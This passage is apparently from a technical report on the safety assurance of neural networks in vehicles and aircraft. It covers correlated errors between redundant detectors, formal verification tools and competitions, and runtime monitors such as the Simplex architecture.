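Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors in the task that matters for the emergency brake. They ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted missed and false detections object by object. Their figures also show how often a second detector is wrong when the first one is:

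| Pair | Both wrong | If one is wrong, the other is too |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one design | 15% | 74% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 10% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7% | 36% |

The detectors in these pairs were wrong about roughly 20% of objects on average, so the last column would show about 20% if their errors were independent. Choosing unrelated designs only halves the overlap.

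The same calculation for Knight and Leveson's programs gives less than 2%, so when one program failed on an input, another picked at random hardly ever failed on it. Networks therefore look much less diverse than hand-written programs, although the comparison is not entirely fair. The programs had a few isolated faults in a task with exact answers, while a detector faces objects that are tiny, distant or half hidden. Some of the failures that detectors share come from the scene itself, and developers can't remove those through training.

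Nagao and Machida also gave one detector the images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart. The share of objects it got wrong in every view fell from 19% with one camera to 10% with five. Adding a second, different detector to the central camera achieved the same reduction. Cameras this close together see nearly the same scene in the same light, so the experiment is weak evidence about pairing a camera with radar, which does not depend on daylight or the colour of clothing.

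Attackers can exploit the errors that networks share. An adversarial image made to fool one network often fools another that the attacker has never had access to, an effect researchers call transfer. Two camera networks are therefore weak protection against someone who puts a specially printed sticker on a sign. Adding a different type of sensor, such as radar, makes the attack harder because the sticker does not change a radar echo in the same way.

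### Correlated errors in large models

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

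Two studies found similar overlap in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

None of these models was detecting pedestrians, and a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong answer makes shared mistakes more likely. Still, the results give reason not to treat separate suppliers as evidence of independence. If two suppliers start from the same pretrained vision model, or buy their labelled images from the same company, their detectors may have the same weaknesses.

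### Voting, and why an ensemble is one channel

A voting rule can't protect equally against every kind of error. Suppose two detectors watch the road. If the car brakes when either reports a pedestrian, it misses only the pedestrians that both miss, but it also brakes for every false detection by either one. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes falsely less often but misses more pedestrians. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) treats disagreement as a separate result, "undecided". This works well if the system can respond safely to disagreement. A railway can turn its signals red, but a car at 100 km/h has no such simple response.

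Voting also fails to use much of the diversity that exists. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Nagao and Machida found a similar problem with detectors. When they counted only objects that at least half of four detectors had found, the precision score was 0.609, slightly above the best single detector's 0.588. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559, even though the five together had fewer errors in common.

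Machine-learning developers often combine several networks in an ensemble, which averages their outputs or takes a vote. The members usually learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights, the change that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found least effective. Ensembles often improve accuracy, but their members are not independent channels. All the members receive the same image, usually on the same chip. If annotators left half-hidden people unlabelled, every member has learned to ignore them. Averaging also allows one confidently wrong member to skew the combined output. In an ASIL split, by contrast, each channel has to achieve the safety goal on its own.

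An ensemble therefore belongs in a fault tree as one basic event, with a failure rate measured on the whole ensemble. Multiplying its members' miss rates would wrongly assume that they fail independently, the same mistake as treating ten consecutive images as ten separate components.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends more thorough forms of diversity, such as different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware, or a different formulation of the problem, but does not specify how much each contributes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much diversity helps, and notes that there is little practical advice on training networks to be diverse.

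### Two networks for one runway sign

The most complete attempt to earn certification credit this way comes from aviation. Dmitriev and his co-authors had argued that a single network for recognising airport signs could meet level D of DO-178C but not level C. Their 2022 paper, *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed closing the gap partly through the system's architecture. A year later, *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, presented an example they had built, which could warn pilots or brake automatically when a taxiing aircraft is about to pass a sign without permission.

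Two networks examine the image from one camera:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which locates and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. A hand-written monitor passes on the first network's output if both networks detect the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. With this arrangement, Dmitriev and colleagues assign each network level D and the whole system level C.

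They examined 23 objectives that level C adds or that the second network affects. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks instead of the final program. They justified the remaining five by the architecture, although their detailed list includes only four: identifying requirements that arise during design, tracing the network to higher-level requirements, showing that tests cover the low-level requirements, and statement coverage. The second network makes it matter less that nobody can obtain this evidence from a network's parameters, but only if the two networks make different mistakes. It doesn't make either network easier to trace.

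Dmitriev and colleagues argue that the two networks' errors are independent because their designs, software, data and developers differ. They measured how closely the two networks' boxes around a sign overlap, not how often both networks give the same wrong answer. A wide spread in correct answers is not evidence that wrong answers are independent. The second network also reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, so that test set offered few errors to compare.

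The comparison is also lenient. The monitor accepts two boxes if their overlap is at least 32% of the total area they cover, so boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass. The researchers chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to catch a particular share of errors. If both networks miss a sign, the monitor can't catch the error because it has no detections to compare.

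Besides a camera, the networks share a set of requirements for their training images, which came from two simulators. The requirements called for signs at three American airports, in four kinds of weather, at distances of 10 to 16 metres, in the morning, in the afternoon, at dawn and at dusk. They did not include night, and if both networks are poor at reading signs then, their different designs and separate developers will not help. Knight and Leveson's students, by contrast, had a specification that an earlier project had checked for gaps.

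The study shows that a team can build two dissimilar networks and fit them into the existing certification framework. The claim that these networks are independent enough for level C remains an assumption.

### What it takes to show independence

Engineers can measure joint failures directly instead of assuming independence, but this takes away much of the benefit of a second channel. Suppose a car needs two detectors that together miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000. By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 encounters without a joint miss, as many as for a single detector with that miss rate. If engineers assumed independence, they would only need to show that each detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 320, which takes fewer than 1,000 encounters, so the assumption would replace more than 99% of the testing.

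Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, at the strictest failure rates, no experiment can confirm that different versions of hand-written software fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom. At more modest targets, engineers can at least look for joint failures where they are most likely, by checking how many of the pedestrians missed by one detector were also missed by the other. If the second detector missed 30 out of 100 such pedestrians, that would rule out independence long before anyone could confirm a very low rate of joint misses.

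The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can reveal such failures but can't prove there are none. The simulator may itself be a common cause of failure, because it omits the same things for both networks.

Diverse redundancy therefore carries over in part. Separate hardware protects a learned component against random failures as well as it protects any other software. A second network usually catches some of the first one's errors, but different code and different developers no longer justify treating the two as independent. Independence is more plausible if the channels use different physical signals, but engineers should still check it. In the brake's fault tree, the radar missed 1 pedestrian in 100. If it missed 1 in 10 of the pedestrians that the camera network missed, for example behind parked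 vans, the probability of the largest cut set would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The split into ASIL D and QM avoids relying on two networks. The network gets no integrity credit, and the full ASIL D requirement falls on a second channel, such as a simple hand-written checker, that engineers can assure by conventional means. They still have to show that a fault in the network can't disable that channel.

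## Formal verification

Besides testing a simple hand-written checker, engineers can prove mathematically that it works for every input. Suppose the brake's software divides distance by closing speed to get the time to collision. The program could pass a thousand tests and still divide by zero on some other input. Engineers can rule that out by proving that the code reaches the division only when the closing speed is above zero.

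Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, describes three kinds of formal method for avionics software. In deductive methods, engineers state what must be true before and after a function runs, and a tool proves that if the first conditions hold, the second will hold after the code runs. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a model of the software can reach. In abstract interpretation, a tool runs the program on ranges of values instead of single values. The helicopter team used the same idea to show that no sum in its network could exceed the range of its number format.

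### Credit under DO-333 and IEC 61508

DO-178C lets developers replace certain forms of testing with formal verification. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation did this early on and found it cost-effective. Airbus, for example, uses formal tools to calculate a program's longest running time and maximum stack use.

The detailed guidance is in a supplement called DO-333. Since its publication, applicants can get credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative to the standard's usual methods, according to the NASA report *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*. NASA still expected developers to need more guidance, so in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, which produced NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

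IEC 61508-3 lists formal proof among its techniques, so developers can use it as part of their case for an integrity level. TR 5469 expresses doubt that formal proof can cover a whole AI application.

A proof shows only that the software has the stated property. The software for the airbag that opened when a car hit a pothole would have passed formal verification, because it did what its specification required.

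### Proof or counterexample

To verify a neural network, engineers choose a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A tool then looks for a proof that the property holds for the whole set, or for a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates it. The two-neuron network used earlier to test coverage measures is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), with a and b between 0 and 1

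The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between a and b. The interval method overestimates because it treats the neurons separately, as if both could output 1 at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of a − b removes this error. If a − b is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. If a − b is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. In both cases, y ≤ 1.

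Intervals alone can't show whether y ≤ 1.5 always holds, but splitting proves that it does. The requirement y ≤ 0.8 fails for the input (1, 0).

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, so a verifier that uses them sometimes returns "unknown". Splitting on every neuron whose sign is undecided is complete, because once all the signs are fixed, the network is a linear function whose maximum is easy to compute.

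The number of cases can double with each undecided neuron, so 300 undecided neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### Linear bounds and branching

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

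y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

This is the exact maximum. The method finds it without splitting because it tracks how each neuron depends on a and b, so the two dependences cancel.

The tool can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound. Slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives y ≥ a − b, which only guarantees y ≥ −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The choice of slopes therefore affects how tight the bound is, and a large network has many slopes to choose.

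The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, tightens the bounds by repeatedly adjusting the slopes of the straight lines that bound each neuron's output. This is the "alpha" in its name. The lines still leave gaps, which add up from layer to layer in a deep network. If the final bound is too loose to prove the property, the tool picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases. The "beta" refers to its method of including these splits in the bounds. The tool discards every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again, a procedure known as branch and bound. Most of the arithmetic runs on a graphics processor, which can work on many cases at once.

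### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known test case for these methods is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original system looked up each answer in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft computers. For the prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

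Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this not enough to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

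They therefore built a verifier, also called Reluplex, and tried to prove ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| other aircraft is distant and much slower | score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| other aircraft is directly ahead | never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
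| other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | "strong right" | proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| large vertical separation | never a strong turn | no answer for the one network tested | |
| large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

These times are much shorter than the worst case suggests. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined the signs of all the others.

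Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The error was in the property, which shows that writing the right requirement can be difficult even for networks with only five inputs.

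The same networks are now an easy benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, taking at most 116 seconds on each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the tools, nnenum, used no graphics processor. In 2017, checking a single property of one network took 50 hours. Some of the improvement comes from faster computers, but most of the properties stated for these networks are now quick enough to recheck after every retraining.

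### How large a network can tools verify?

The annual competition has since moved on to harder problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller ones, solved 46%.

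The largest network in both years was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 2025 results for alpha-beta-CROWN show that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
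| classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many neurons can change sign within the chosen set of inputs than on how many parameters it has. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons' signs fixed. How the problems were chosen also makes the shares of problems solved unrepresentative of typical success rates. The transformer benchmark, for instance, excludes problems that a basic method could prove or a standard attack could break.

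The VGG16 results are 17 proofs and one counterexample for small sets of images, so they don't show that a tool can verify how the network behaves on images in general.

### Robustness is not recognition

Most of the image problems ask for local robustness. Engineers take one test image x and require the network to give the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs by more than a small amount ε:

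F(x′) = F(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof covers every image in that range, including adversarial ones, so it is much stronger than testing a few altered copies. But these images all look the same to a person. If a cloud dims the scene by 10%, bright pixels change by about 25 steps, which puts the image far outside the proven set, and a different coat on a pedestrian puts it even further outside.

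Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right, since a detector that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust. Engineers can require the correct label instead of an unchanged answer, but then a person has to label each image, and the proof still covers only inputs within ε of that image. Nobody can specify "pedestrian" for all images, so there is no larger set of inputs for which the right answer is known.

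Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. One classifier in the 2026 competition got 83.5% of the images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark right and was provably robust to changes of two brightness steps on 66%. For changes of eight steps, a network with the same design was right on 57% and provably robust on 35%. The ordinary classifier that Cima and colleagues cite got more than 93% of the images right. A car maker is unlikely to accept so many extra mistakes in return for proofs about such small changes.

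The results are also discouraging on the road-sign benchmark, which contains 45 robustness problems for compact networks that recognise German traffic signs. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them and proved none.

### Properties closer to the real task

Some benchmarks replace arbitrary pixel changes with changes that could happen to a real camera. MetaRoom, for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves or turns slightly. PyRAT, a French verifier, solved all 100 problems in 2025, 97 of them with proofs. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so any real robot would immediately move outside the proven range.

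Another approach uses a second network to generate the input for the one under test. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead. The network under test estimates the distance from the picture, and the verification tool checks whether the estimate stays close to the original distance. The tool searches five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it checks a property that matters for driving. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in twelve.

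These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it can't produce a vehicle in fog, the proof doesn't cover vehicles in fog, and nobody can prove that a generator covers every real scene. Engineers would have to compare the generator's images with real ones, just as they have to validate a simulator before relying on tests in it.

The object-detection benchmark is the closest to the pedestrian detector. It uses a reduced version of the YOLO detector on 52-by-52-pixel images and requires at least one box to keep identifying the object correctly when the pixels change slightly. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases. The requirement is sensible, since a single correct box could be enough to trigger the brakes, but the benchmark covers only slight pixel changes in those 72 cases.

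Properties are easier to define for networks that work with physical measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Its requirements include the range expected for the estimate given certain ranges of sensor readings, and how the estimate should change when readings shift in one direction. Six tools settled all 62 problems in 2025, with 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples. An engineer could act on any of the counterexamples, because each violates a rule with a physical meaning.

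### Closing the loop

A network that controls a vehicle affects its own next input, so the vehicle can become unsafe even if each output is reasonable on its own. To verify safety, engineers add a plant model, which is a set of equations for how the vehicle moves.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present 12 such problems. In one, a small network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration behind another car. Both are travelling at 30 to 32 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the car in front starts to brake. For the next five seconds, the distance must stay at or above

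10 + 1.4 · v

where v is the following car's speed, so at 30 metres per second the limit is 52 metres. The tool calculates every acceleration that the network could command from the possible starting states, then every state that the cars could reach a tenth of a second later. It repeats this 50 times. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, completed the proof in about three seconds.

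The same approach can fail because overestimates carry over from each step to the next. For a spacecraft docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew so fast that CORA's analysis was inconclusive. Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single states can help. For a robot steering around an obstacle, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

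A closed-loop check can also reveal problems that a check of the network alone would miss. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, uses nine small networks to tell a pilot when to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is already descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proves that the aircraft meets this requirement for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but finds violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, only the slowest descent is safe. The violations are losses of the required vertical separation, not collisions, because the aircraft are at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

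All these proofs depend on the plant model. The car-following equations include air drag but not wet roads or hills, and they assume that the network receives the true distance and speeds. If a camera network supplies a wrong distance, the proof no longer applies.

### When rounding defeats a proof

Many verifiers assume that a network is computed with exact arithmetic, but the computer in the car rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows how much the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. A verifier may assume one order while the deployed program uses another.

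Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker could exploit floating-point error in verifiers. They found inputs that violated robustness claims from a complete verifier, and constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness in Reluplex, which measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but could not guarantee soundness.

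Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so for 2026 they specified a single software version for checking them. If a counterexample is valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof.

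For a safety function, engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stricter property than they need. If y must stay below 5, proving that it stays below 4.99 is enough, as long as they can also show that rounding never changes y by more than 0.01. Valot and colleagues found much smaller differences in 32-bit code, but they compared only test samples, so their results don't prove a limit for every input. A verifier can instead include the rounding in its own calculation. PyRAT's developers say that it does this on ordinary processors, but they don't claim the same for graphics processors. Quantisation changes the weights as well as the rounding, so engineers should verify the quantised network rather than the original.

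### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so none of the properties was true. CORA nevertheless reported 18 of them as proved, and the American tool NeuralSAT reported 12. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and one for alpha-beta-CROWN. These totals include invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs because they waste time but don't make an unsafe network look safe.

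Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make proofs easy to check too, a verifier can produce a certificate that records each step. For the two-neuron network, a certificate for y ≤ 1.5 would contain the split on the sign of a − b and a short argument for each case. When a is at least b, y equals a − b. Since a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0, y is at most 1, so it cannot exceed 1.5. The other case works the same way with a and b exchanged. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities in each case rule out y > 1.5, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

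*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that engineers should prove the certificate checker correct, because verifiers are usually too complex for that. The verifier Marabou's first checker was a C++ program, which raised the same doubts about rounding and bugs as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved both the checker and the mathematics behind it correct.

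Proof certificates fit DO-178C's rules for tool qualification well, because those rules apply only when nobody checks a tool's output. Developers could concentrate on the small program that checks them and treat the verifier as an untrusted source of proofs. It would then matter much less that an AI system had written most of a tool like Vibecheck.

Certificates can be very long, however, because they may need an argument for every branch. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), finding a way to keep them short for all networks would settle a major open problem in computer science, and such a way may not exist. Few tools produce certificates so far. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring certificates in the competition is a longer-term goal, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that the newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees have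 no certified checkers yet.

### Control networks and camera networks

Formal verification still works for small control networks whose inputs are physical quantities. Such a network may have only five inputs, so engineers can write requirements that cover its whole operating range, and current tools can often prove or disprove them in minutes. A proof gives the same kind of evidence as one for hand-written code, provided that it accounts for rounding and the plant model is accurate. It may also be easier to keep up to date, since engineers can rerun the tool after retraining without understanding the new weights.

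Formal verification doesn't work as evidence that a pedestrian detector recognizes pedestrians correctly. Tools can prove that small changes to chosen images don't alter the detector's output, which is useful against sensor noise and some attacks, but these proofs cover almost none of the images the car will encounter.

Engineers can still use proofs for the emergency brake if they split the safety argument at the detector's output. They could prove that the car stops in time if the detector reports a pedestrian at least 40 metres away and locates the person to within 50 centimetres. The proof would cover the braking software, the timing and the modelled motion of the car. Engineers would still need to test the detector on separate encounters to measure how often it meets those two conditions.

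## Runtime monitors and simple fallbacks

Engineers have long used components that they can neither prove correct nor fully test, by letting them act only within limits that a trusted component enforces. For example, a lift's control software can command any speed, but a mechanical governor stops the cabin if it moves too fast. The equivalent for a neural network is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network while it runs and can switch to a safe fallback.

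### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Lui Sha in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). It has a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. In a self-driving car, for example, it might only brake.

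A safety filter is similar to Simplex, but it changes a dangerous command as little as necessary instead of switching controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between them. Filters can make the commands chatter, or jump rapidly back and forth. Simplex has to switch before the system leaves the region from which the safe controller can recover, so the network has little freedom if that region is small.

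Both designs let engineers retrain a network without losing the evidence for the monitor, an advantage that few other techniques offer for learned software. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when that controller changes.

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes patterns that developers can choose from. One is a fallback that doesn't use AI, which may be as simple as cutting the power. Another is a supervisor that keeps the network's commands within a safe range. A third is to use several learned channels with voting, but Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, reserve this for systems with neither a fallback nor known safe limits.

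### One decision cycle

A monitor has to predict, because a system that hasn't yet broken a rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in what they call the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is no longer in the safe set, which contains only the states from which it can stop in time.

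Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a parked lorry 16.5 metres away. It can brake at 7.5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. The network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

1. The monitor predicts the result of obeying. In a tenth of a second, the car would travel 1.51 metres and reach 15.2 metres per second, with 14.99 metres left.
2. It compares this state with the safe set. The stopping distance is v²/2a, which at 15.2 metres per second is 15.4 metres, so the predicted state is unsafe.
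3. It rejects the command and brakes. From its current speed the car needs 15 metres to stop, so it stops 1.5 metres short of the lorry.

If the monitor had checked only the current state, it would have allowed the command, and a tenth of a second later it would have been too late to intervene. A real monitor also has to allow for delay in the brakes. At this speed, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 3 metres to the stopping distance.

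### When the integrity requirement can move to the monitor

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply the idea behind the split into ASIL D and QM to monitors, under both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. They assign the whole requirement to the monitor, provided that developers find and remove anything that could make the monitor and the network fail together or let a failure in one spread to the other.

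Aviation has a standard for this pattern, ASTM F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has no such limit in its title. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions. According to the AI Standards Hub's entry on the standard, the monitor and fallback must still meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment sets.

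Moving the requirement to the monitor is justified only if the monitor can judge safety from trusted inputs, acts soon enough, is independent of the network and has a safe state to go to. How hard this is depends on the application:

| Condition | Speed limit for a robot arm | Ground-collision avoidance | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted inputs | sensors in the joints | position, motion and a terrain map | a second perception system |
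| Soon enough | if the limit allows for braking delay | if the monitor predicts the recovery manoeuvre | only up to a certain speed |
| Independence | separate sensors and controller | separate from whoever is flying | separate sensors and algorithm |
| Safe state | arm stopped | wings level and climbing | car stopped, though not on every road |

Even when a system meets all four conditions, there is a limit to how often the network can give dangerous commands. Suppose it gives one an hour and the monitor fails to stop 1 in 10,000 of them. The system then fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is ten times the limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

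### Robot arms and aircraft

A robot arm is the easiest of the three cases. If the arm always moves slowly enough for contact to be harmless, the monitor needs only the joint sensors and doesn't have to track people. A faster arm needs a trusted sensor to detect people, such as the light sensor on a press. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns against limits that are too tight, because the network then behaves like the limiter and there is no reason to use a network.

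Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a test of the pattern with the industrial company Hitachi. A simulated arm, trained by trial and error, moved a workpiece while a worker entered its space in various ways. Across 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure made the arm safer, and using all of them together worked best. The measures also sometimes stopped the arm when it would have finished safely without them. The institute considered the lost productivity acceptable, which is plausible for a robot that can start again.

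The best evidence for aircraft comes from a case in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

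The same monitor would work if a neural network were flying, because it depends only on where the aircraft is heading and where the ground is. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, however, so its safe state is temporary, and a pilot or control system has to take over after the climb.

### Who checks for a missed pedestrian?

A monitor can easily check the emergency brake's hand-written part. If the detector reports a pedestrian ahead and the software doesn't brake, the monitor brakes. But when the detector misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty road. The monitor can catch that mistake only if it has its own way of detecting the pedestrian.

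*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds such a monitor from lidar and an older algorithm that involves no learning. The algorithm uses the angle between neighbouring laser points to separate obstacles from the ground. It can't tell a pedestrian from a post, but a car has to avoid both. The monitor checks whether the network has also found each obstacle that the lidar finds. If the network has missed one that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop, the monitor brakes.

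Because engineers can analyse this algorithm, they can say what it will detect. Under stated conditions, it always finds an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. This gives a maximum stopping distance D, and from it a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. For obstacles at least 75 centimetres tall, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. They assumed a delay of only 10 milliseconds, although they report that the algorithm alone takes 40 milliseconds on an embedded computer. With a delay of half a second, the limit would drop to 52 km/h.

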